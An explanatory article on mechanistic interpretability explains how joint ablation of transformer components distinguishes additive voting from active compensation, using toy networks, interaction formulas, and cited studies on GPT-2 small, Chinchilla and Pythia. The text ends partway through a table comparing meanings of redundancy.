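# Joint ablation tests: do parallel components of a neural network add their votes or compensate for each other?

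## What are additive voting and active compensation?

In a joint ablation test, researchers switch off parts of a trained neural network, first one at a time and then several together, and check whether the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages. A part that can be switched off on its own is called a component, and switching it off is called ablation. The test comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. It matters most for parallel components, which seem to do the same job. They may all contribute at once, or some may contribute only when another is missing.

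The question arose from a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three components that copy the right name into the model's prediction, then switched off all three. Surprisingly, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later removed the same three components in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and also saw little damage. One possible explanation is additive voting, where other components had been pushing towards "Mary" all along and enough of that push remained. Another is active compensation, where other components pushed harder once the three were gone.

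### The running sum inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every component adds a vector of its own. The components are arranged in twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's stream separately. A component "reads" the stream when it takes the current sum as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

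After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the sum by a number that grows with the overall size of the vector. A fixed matrix then converts the result into logits, one unnormalised score for every token that could come next. With e for the initial encoding, c₁ to cₙ for the outputs of the components, σ for the divisor and W for the matrix:

logits = W (e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / σ

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the competing answer. If the right answer, "Mary", scores 14 and "John" scores 11, the margin is 3, and the model rates "Mary" about twenty times as probable. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives several reasons for measuring effects on the margin. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the margin, and the margin registers partial effects that leave the ranking of the names unchanged. The margin is also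 a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so as long as σ stays the same, each component's output adds a definite amount to it, which is the component's direct effect.

Every transformer adds up its components' outputs, whichever hypothesis is true of it, so this sum is not evidence of additive voting. Components after the first layer also compute their outputs from what earlier ones wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. The cancellation grows with the strength of the earlier layer's output and occurs even when nothing is ablated. In those models, a removal in one layer should therefore normally change the next layer's output. The researchers saw no such pattern in the other two families, one of which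 is GPT-2.

### Three ways to remove a component

When experimenters remove a component's output from the sum, they have to decide what to replace it with. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the Mary-minus-John margin on the sentence under study. It adds 0.5 on average over a reference set of sentences, and −1.0 on one sentence where "John" is the right answer.

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. The head now adds nothing, and the margin loses 2.0.
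- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over the reference set. The head still adds 0.5, so the margin loses 1.5.
- Resample ablation replaces the output with the one from the other sentence. The head now adds −1.0, and the margin loses 3.0.

These losses differ by a factor of two even before counting how later components respond. Zero is the hardest value to defend as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for the model. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suggest that later components may depend on the average output as a kind of constant. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a study of how to remove behaviours from a model by ablation, argues for the mean on the grounds that it is the best general estimate of a withheld value.

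The result then depends heavily on the reference set. For each sentence template, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice. Resample ablation has the advantage of inserting a value that the network actually produces on some input, but single draws vary a lot. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took its replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

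*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classifies all three methods as total ablation and adding random noise to an output as partial ablation. It also classifies replacing an output with one from a matched counterpart of the current sentence as partial, because the counterpart depends on the sentence and may reveal some of the information the ablation was supposed to hide.

### The two hypotheses

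In additive voting, every component in a group pushes the margin in the same direction, and ablating any of them doesn't change what the others write. In active compensation, at least one of the remaining components writes something different after the ablation, and this change restores part of the lost margin.

Neither definition depends on whether the model still gets the answer right. A small example shows why. A network has two heads, A and B, and its remaining components together push 1 logit towards the wrong name. An experimenter zero-ablates A, and σ stays constant. All figures are contributions to the margin in logits.

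| Case | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, intact | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Voting, A ablated | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Compensation, intact | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Compensation, A ablated | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Both networks answer correctly in every row, with a margin of 3 before the ablation and 1 after it. They differ in head B's contribution, which stays at 2 in the voting network but rises from 0 to 2 in the compensating one.

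*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) calls the margin that additive voting predicts the no-response baseline. It is the intact margin minus the contribution that the ablation removed, or the margin that would remain if nothing else changed. For the voting network it is 3 − 2 = 1, which is the margin the experimenter measures. For the compensating network it is 3 − 4 = −1, which would mean a wrong answer, but B's response adds 2 and brings the margin to 1.

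Real networks can do some of both. For example, B might contribute 1 in the intact network and 2 after the ablation. Some outcomes also fit neither hypothesis. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes cases of breakage, where later components do worse after an ablation and add to the damage. It also shows that the final normalisation can restore part of a loss. Removing a head often shrinks the summed vector and therefore σ, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges the remaining contributions. The margin then partly recovers even though the remaining components' outputs haven't changed.

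### Compensation within a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to logits, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout. Compensation in this sense therefore involves no learning or retraining, and the network needs no mechanism for detecting damage. A later component computes the same function, but its output changes because its input, the running sum, lacks what the ablated component would have added.

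McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with toy circuits of two components, in which the earlier component writes 2. In one circuit, the later component writes 0 when it reads that 2 and writes 2 otherwise, so the total is 2 with or without the earlier component. In the other circuit, which they call erasure, the later component writes the negative of whatever it reads. It writes −2 in the intact circuit and 0 after the ablation, so the total is 0 both times. Erasure still counts as active compensation under the definition above, because the surviving component's output changes and the change offsets the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent repair works this way, with certain components always opposing a signal and having less to oppose once it is gone. On their account, "compensation" poorly describes what such a component is for,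 since it does the same thing in the intact model.

A component can respond to an ablation only if it comes later in the network than the ablated component. Heads in the same layer read the same sum, so they cannot respond to each other's removal. Whether a layer's MLP can respond to the removal of a head in that layer depends on the model's design. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after the heads, so it can respond. In the Pythia models, which researchers often use for such experiments, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel. As Rushing and Nanda note, this means that only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation of a head in the last layer.

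It is less clear why training should produce components that respond in a helpful direction. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues then observed compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still contribute where developers use it.

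### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task researchers have most often used to study these questions. In each sentence, one person gives something to another, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 logits across 100,000 of these sentences and ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time.

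They traced most of this performance to 26 attention heads. To solve the task, the model has to detect that one name occurs twice and then produce the other one. Several heads in the earlier layers detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John") use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The name movers, the three components from the opening puzzle, then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two negative name movers attend to the same name and lower its logit; Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers contribute little to the right name's logit in the intact model but matter more when the name movers are removed.

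The architecture prevents two of the eight backup heads from compensating for missing name movers. Researchers label heads by layer and number. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the two backups are 9.0 and 9.7. A head in layer 9 cannot read the output of heads in layers 9 or 10, so 9.0 and 9.7 produce exactly the same output whether or not the name movers are present. Any change in their contribution to the margin must come from the final normalisation. The other six backups are in layers 10 and 11 and can respond, though the four in layer 10 can respond only to 9.6 and 9.9.

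### What depends on the difference

Researchers commonly rate a component's importance by how much damage its removal does. If components vote, little damage means that the component contributed little, but if they compensate, it could also mean that the main component was removed and others took over its work. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component whose removal is perfectly repaired is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and they conclude that its "true effect" becomes unclear. Backups are also hard to rate. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement of it in that model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude more generally that when the effect of removing one component depends on the presence of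 another, importance is no longer a property of the component alone.

This distinction also affects explanations of whole behaviours, which may list the direct effects of components in the intact model. Under additive voting, subtracting the effects of any removed voters from the intact margin predicts the margin after their removal. Under compensation, the list describes only the intact model, and it may leave out components that would produce the behaviour after a removal.

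The distinction matters to people who want to remove a capability from a model. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have suppressed toxic outputs by intervening on selected attention heads, and *Circuit Breaking* pursued a similar aim by cutting connections between components. Disabling a single component can fail under either hypothesis. An engineer can calculate in advance how many components to remove to bring the margin below zero if they add votes, but if they compensate, other important components may become apparent only after the first removal, so the engineer has to measure the model again.

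The same uncertainty affects compression, where developers store weights at lower precision or delete some of them to make a model cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of ten heads in a small Pythia model, deliberately using poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54. Someone who saw only the change in margin would conclude that the heads were nearly undamaged, and might compress a larger model in the same way. But Gupta and colleagues found that the rest of the network compensates for a smaller share of the loss in larger models.

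## Why can single ablations not tell the two apart?

In the toy example, ablating head A causes a 2-logit drop in both networks, so the drop alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in how much A contributed before the ablation, which has to be measured separately.

### Total effect, direct effect and the gap between them

A component's total effect is the damage from ablating it when everything after it can change in response. The experimenter can measure its direct effect without ablation, by applying W and the intact σ to the component's output alone and taking the difference between the two answers' scores. McGrath and colleagues show that this gives the same result as zero-ablating the component while holding σ and all the other components at their intact values.

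If nothing else responds and σ stays constant, the total effect equals the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = direct contribution removed − total effect

Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In the toy example, this difference is 2 − 2 = 0 for the voting network and 4 − 2 = 2 for the compensating one.

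The first term depends on the replacement value. The head in the earlier comparison of ablation methods adds 2.0 logits, but resample ablation removes 3.0. If the margin then falls by only 2.0, self-repair has made up the other 1.0, even though the drop equals the head's original contribution.

The gap is most informative for components that write fairly directly to the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through the later layers that read from them. Ablating an early layer produces a negative gap because later components lose an input they depend on. Some compensation could still occur, but the losses would outweigh it. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading a component's contribution through W is less reliable for components further from the output, and argue that this is why researchers had found compensating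 components only in late layers.

### Four explanations for a small total effect

Without the direct effect, a small total effect has at least four explanations. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Direct effect | What the rest of the network does | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak component | 0.2 logits | Stays the same | 0.2 logits |
| One vote among twenty | 0.2 logits | Nineteen others still add 0.2 each | 0.2 logits |
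| Compensated primary | 3.0 logits | Later components add 2.8 | 0.2 logits |
| Saturated readout | 3.0 logits | Stays the same | Less than 0.001 in probability |

In the last row, the experimenter measures the probability of the right answer over the wrong one instead of the margin. The margin falls by 3.0, from 10 to 7, but both values correspond to near certainty, so the probability hardly changes.

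The direct effect also reveals the compensated primary, because 3.0 is far more than 0.2. It doesn't distinguish the weak component from the voter, whose direct and total effects are identical. Those two differ in the other nineteen components, which the experimenter has not ablated. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to what philosophers of causation call overdetermination. If several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing them one at a time can miss all of them.

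In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort lists of integers and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Removing one component from a certain group lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8. Ye attributes the difference to components compensating for one another. But Ye counted a list as correct only if every item was right, so even if the components simply added their votes, accuracy could have held up until too few votes remained. The accuracy figures don't show whether any remaining component changed its output.

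### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues were the first to examine this across a whole model. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. They recorded every layer's direct effect on this logit, ablated one layer, and recorded the direct effects again.

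McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, total effects were smaller, because the direct effects of later layers changed in ways that compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the predicted token also lowered it less after the ablation.

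To measure the response across all prompts, they added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct effect. The relationship was strongest for attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The response was partial for every attention layer past layer 13, and in the middle layers it restored about 70% of the lost logits.

The source of the response depended on the depth of the ablation. Other attention layers contributed considerably after early ablations. Ablating layer 23 produced the most predictable repair in the study, and almost all of that response came from MLP layers opposing the predicted token less than before, with little sign of another attention layer taking over.

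These results rule out purely additive voting between the layers of this model, since later layers changed their contributions. They don't show which heads were responsible, because McGrath and colleagues ablated and measured whole layers, and each attention layer contains many heads. They also leave open whether layer 20 only made up for the lost logits or also replaced information that other layers would have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that answering this would take experiments with multiple ablations.

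### Single heads on general text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on The Pile, a large, varied text collection, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models. They applied resample ablation and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. Because a head tends to matter for only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

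Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all three model families. The repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the damage from the ablation. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token better without the head.

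This variation makes averages hard to interpret. An average self-repair of 60% could mean that the network restores 60% of the loss on every token, or all of it on some tokens and none on others. The percentage also becomes extreme when the direct effect is close to zero.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer, through a mechanism they call anti-erasure. It works like the erasure circuit in the previous section, except that the later component cancels only part of the signal. If a head adds 1.0 logit to the right token and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is then 0.7 by the gap measure.

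A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Which neuron helped most varied by prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out, so the few helpful ones don't show the layer's full response.

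They also suggest why a later head might take over. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer updates the running sum, which is a draft of the answer, to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also signals that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

In support, they found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input. They also saw the backup name movers copying names on ordinary text, so these heads do more than back up other heads on the indirect object task. But they report anecdotally that some basic types of head don't seem to undergo self-repair. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of putting the network into a state that no real input would produce.

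### What the gap leaves open

A positive gap means that something offset part of the loss. It could be a backup that contributes more, an opposing component that subtracts less, or rescaling by the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair on average to this rescaling.

Gupta and colleagues divide the gap into these three parts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they zero-ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in the indirect object task. The repair totalled 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from all other surviving components together, and 0.14 from normalisation. An experimenter who knew only the total could easily have credited all of it to backups.

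The middle figure is a net sum, which can hide compensation. After a similar intervention in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the other attention heads increased their contribution by only 0.07 logits overall. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented a selected group of those heads from responding, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled most of this group's compensation, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that nothing compensated.

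The size of the gap is also weak evidence of how a component responds to damage. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, deleting a component tests only one level of damage. At that level, a remaining component that switches on once the damage passes some threshold can have the same output as one that responds in proportion to the damage.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Even a researcher who ablates every component in turn may miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a network with a primary and two candidate components, b and n. The network's push towards the right answer is

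output = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 while the primary is present and 0 after its removal. Both candidates have an activation of 1 in the intact network, and ablating a candidate sets its activation to 0. Candidate n doesn't appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant by design.

| Removed | q | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
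| Primary and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary and n | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the primary is present, the factor 1 − q is 0, so removing b does not change the output. Removing n does not change it either. The gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, are also zero for both. b and n therefore have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three quantities must be equal for both. Once the primary is removed, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

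The primary looks just as dispensable, since removing it alone leaves the output at 1. None of the three single ablations in this network causes damage, although the output depends entirely on the primary and b.

The construction also shows that the definition of active compensation depends on where a researcher draws component boundaries. The activation of b stays at 1, and the factor 1 − q determines how much of it reaches the output. If that factor belongs to the backup, the backup's output rises from 0 to 1 when the primary is ablated. If it belongs to a later component, that component responds instead.

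This proves that such a network can exist, but real backups are easier to detect. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small together contribute 0.57 logits to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. Single ablations still identify them poorly. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of ablating each one alone, then calculated how often a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head. The result was 60% with zero ablation and at most 75% with the other replacement values they tried, compared with 50% for guessing. The best gradient-based score they calculated in the intact model reached 67%.

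The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact model. This ranked a backup above a non-backup 93% of the time. But heads that are active together can't necessarily replace one another. When they removed the name movers along with other heads, removing randomly chosen heads gave a margin closer to the one they got by removing the known backups than removing the eight highest-ranked heads did.

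## What does each hypothesis predict when components are removed together?

Joint ablation shows whether a network can do without two components at the same time. Let D(A) be the damage from ablating component A alone, measured as the drop in margin. D(B) is the damage from ablating B alone, and D(AB) is the damage from ablating both in the same run. The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

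I(A,B) = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose ablating A causes 1.0 logit of damage, ablating B causes 0.5, and ablating both causes 2.1. The interaction is 2.1 − (1.0 + 0.5) = +0.6. Damage is superadditive when the interaction is positive, subadditive when it is negative, and additive when it is zero.

The same number measures how much B's effect depends on A. In this example, ablating B increases the damage by 0.5 while A is present. Once A is gone, ablating B increases the damage from 1.0 to 2.1, so its effect is now 1.1, or 0.6 larger. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues interpret interactions between attention heads this way in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). The formula is symmetric in A and B, so A's effect also grows by 0.6 once B is gone. We therefore can't tell from the interaction which of the two is the primary and which is the backup.

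### Five small networks

Each network below has two components, A and B. The rest of the network adds a constant 1 to the margin, the experimenter uses zero ablation, and σ stays the same.

- Voters: A writes 2 and B writes 1, both straight into the margin.
- Capped sum: A and B each write 2, and a later unit passes on their sum up to a maximum of 2, or min(A + B, 2).
- Threshold backup: A writes 2. B writes 2 if A is absent and 0 otherwise.
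- Proportional compensator: A writes 2, and B writes 1 − A/2. B's output is therefore 0 while A is intact and 1 once A is gone.
- Chain: A and B each write 2, and a later unit passes on the smaller of the two, or min(A, B).

| Network | Intact margin | Without A | Without B | Without both | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
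| Capped sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Threshold backup | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Proportional compensator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Chain | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The voters show zero interaction, as additive voting predicts. The threshold backup and the proportional compensator show positive interaction, as active compensation predicts, because B's response offsets some or all of the loss of A until the experimenter removes B too.

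But the capped sum has the same margins as the threshold backup in all four conditions, even though none of its components responds when the experimenter removes A. In the capped sum, B writes 2 whether or not A is present, and the later unit still passes on 2, whereas in the threshold backup, B's output rises from 0 to 2 when A is removed. Any statistic calculated from the four margins must be the same for both networks, so a positive interaction alone can't prove compensation. To tell the networks apart, the experimenter has to examine B itself, for example by freezing it at its intact output while ablating A.

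A and B in the capped sum meet the definition of additive voting, since both push the margin up and neither changes its output. Voting therefore predicts zero interaction only if every step between the voters and the measurement is linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a related result for one component and all the routes around it: their interaction is zero if the later computation is a weighted sum plus a constant over the range the experiment covers. Otherwise, the interaction's maximum size depends on how sharply the later computation curves and how far the change of input moves the component and the routes around it. The measure itself can also be nonlinear, as with a probability already close to 1.

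A non-zero interaction does imply a response when B comes after A, both write straight into the margin, and σ is constant. B's effect is then what it writes, so the interaction equals the change in B's output when A is removed. This change is 0 for the voter, 2 for the threshold backup and 1 for the proportional compensator. These conditions are most plausible for heads near the end of a network.

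Even then, the response does not have to come from a backup. If B in the proportional compensator writes −A/2 instead of 1 − A/2, it becomes a partial eraser, which subtracts 1 while A is present and nothing once A is removed. The damages are now D(A) = 1, D(B) = −1 and D(AB) = 1, so the interaction is still +1. The negative D(B) distinguishes the eraser from a backup, because ablating an eraser alone improves the margin.

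The chain has a negative interaction because both single ablations remove the same 2 logits, so adding their effects counts that loss twice. A chain can also be partial. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin directly, and B reads A's output and adds half as much, another 1. Ablating A lowers the margin by 3, ablating B lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3 − (3 + 1) = −1. Its size equals the part of A's effect that passes through B.

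A pair test can detect compensation only within the pair, so a zero interaction doesn't rule out compensation by a third component. If we add a third component C to the voters, and C writes 2 whenever A is absent, then ablating A no longer changes the output, while ablating B alone or A and B together lowers it by 1. The interaction between A and B is still zero, although C fully compensates for A.

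### Sets of three or more

With more than two components, the joint damage can contain interactions that no pair shows. Both Vaidyanathan and colleagues and Gong and colleagues break it down by inclusion and exclusion. For three components:

D(ABC) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

The last term is whatever the single damages and the pair interactions leave unexplained. For any set T, the general formula is

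I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of T, and the bars stand for the number of components in a set. The damage of the full set has a plus sign, the damages of the sets with one fewer component have a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating as the sets get smaller.

In one example of a capped sum, three voters each write 1 and a later unit passes on at most 2. The table omits the constant because it doesn't affect the damages.

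| Removed | Sum of the votes | Passed on | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Any one | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each pair has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. The three pair interactions predict a joint damage of 3, but the actual damage is 2, so the three-way interaction is −1. This negative sign only corrects the total of the pairs and doesn't indicate a chain, so the sign of a three-way interaction doesn't mean the same thing as the sign of a pair interaction.

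If each voter wrote 2 instead of 1, removing any two would cause no damage, and the whole effect would appear in a three-way interaction of +2. An experimenter who never removed more than two at once would conclude that none of the three voters mattered.

The number of possible ablations doubles with each added component. The three name movers and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small have 2,047 non-empty subsets. Researchers therefore often treat a group as one component, or report the damage from removing the whole group minus the sum of the damages from removing each component alone. That difference combines all pairwise and higher-order interactions into one number, which is +2 for the three voters that write 1 each.

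As another shortcut, Gong and colleagues remove a known group of components and measure how much a candidate's effect changes. They prove that this change equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of the group. In the example with votes of 1, ablating C causes no drop in the intact network and a drop of 1 once A and B are gone. The terms that link C to A and B also add up to 1 (1 + 1 − 1). Each candidate needs only two ablation runs, however large the group is, but the result doesn't show which members of the group caused the change.

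How two components interact also depends on which others are missing. In the same example, once C is ablated, the votes of A and B add up to 2. Ablating A then causes a drop of 1, ablating B causes a drop of 1, and ablating both causes a drop of 2. So A and B interact in the intact network, but their effects simply add once C is gone.

This also happens in trained models. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ran GPT-2 small on the indirect object task with all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads switched on or off. For each pair of heads, they recorded the most negative and most positive interactions. These averaged about −0.27 and +0.17 logits across the three pairs of name movers, so the sign depended on which other heads were switched on. An experimenter who reports a single interaction for a pair should therefore also report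 which other components were ablated.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar arrangements as logic gates, in which one component (the receiver) receives the outputs of several others (the senders). In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all the senders are present. In an OR gate, it needs just one of them, and in an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

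They built all three gates in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads as senders. Each head writes 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second head writes 1.5. The receiver uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to compute a function of the heads' sum, x. The last column is calculated from the interaction formula.

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads present | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
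|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AND gate behaves like the chain, and the ADDER gate behaves like the voters. The OR gate's formula is equivalent to min(x, 1), so the gate is a capped sum, and neither sender responds when the other is removed. But the threshold backup would also look like an OR gate in an ablation test, so the OR label doesn't show whether any component compensates for another.

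Researchers can search for such gates by noising or denoising. Noising runs the model on the normal, or clean, sentence and replaces one component's output with its output on a corrupted sentence. For the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues corrupt the sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Alice". Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and inserts one component's output from the clean run.

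*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains why noising and denoising find different gates, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) restates the reason in terms of starting states. In noising, all senders start at 1. Setting either sender of an AND gate to 0 shuts the gate, so noising finds both. It misses the senders of an OR gate, because setting one to 0 changes nothing while the other is still at 1. In denoising, all senders start at 0. Restoring either sender of an OR gate opens the gate, so denoising finds both. It misses the senders of an AND gate, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still at 0. Both methods find the senders of an ADDER gate.

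For two senders that don't respond to each other, the difference between the two methods is exactly the interaction. Noising measures A's effect while B is present, and denoising measures it while B is absent. Removing B changes A's effect from 1 to 0 in the AND gate (−1) and from 0 to 1 in the OR gate (+1). In a full network, denoising leaves every other component corrupted too, so the difference combines A's interactions with all of them.

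Noising and denoising can both miss a dormant backup. The threshold backup writes 0 in the clean run, so noising it has no effect, and denoising it only inserts a 0 into the corrupted run. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in GPT-2 small, comes close to this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its noising and denoising effects differed by only 0.07 logits, but the damage from ablating it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits after they removed the name movers.

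Automated searches for circuits have a related problem. A greedy search ablates connections one by one and leaves out those that seem unimportant. In an OR gate, it discards the first sender it tests and keeps the second, which has become essential, so the order of the search determines which sender stays in the circuit. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients keep all the other connections intact, and Chen and colleagues show that these methods miss both senders.

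Chen and colleagues looked for gates in GPT-2 small by running both searches on the indirect object task. They classified connections that appeared only under noising as AND, those that appeared only under denoising as OR, and those that appeared under both as ADDER. They then removed either one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the KL divergence, which grows as the model's predicted probabilities move further from the original ones. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak confirmation, because they had selected these connections for having little effect under noising.

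The method also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits at equal size. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of ADDER, AND and OR connections, while the other two search methods found far fewer OR connections. Because the proportions vary with the search method, they don't show how common each arrangement is in the model.

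The kinds of heads in each gate are more informative. The senders of an AND gate usually had different functions. For example, some heads that detect the repeated name needed input both from heads that find duplicate tokens and from heads that look at the previous token. The senders of an OR gate nearly always had the same function, so they could be either interchangeable voters or backups. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the final output, as expected of heads that mostly write directly to the margin.

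### Two meanings of redundancy

In ordinary language, a part is redundant if another part can do its work. Removing either one alone should then do little damage and removing both should do a lot, which gives a positive interaction. The backup name movers fit this description. When Gong and colleagues removed them together with the name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. But some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result, where the joint damage is less than the sum.

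The confusion probably comes from a convention in research on model inputs. As Aghilar and colleagues describe it, a positive interaction means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. This works for gains from adding parts. In the capped sum, adding A alone, B alone, or both to a network that lacks both components gains 2, so the interaction between the gains is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. The interaction between the damages is +2. For a pair, these interactions always have opposite signs, so applying the convention to damages reverses the labels.

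| Arrangement | Removing one | Removing both | Interaction of damages | Interaction of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters with an uncapped sum | Costs its own share | Costs both shares | Zero | Zero |
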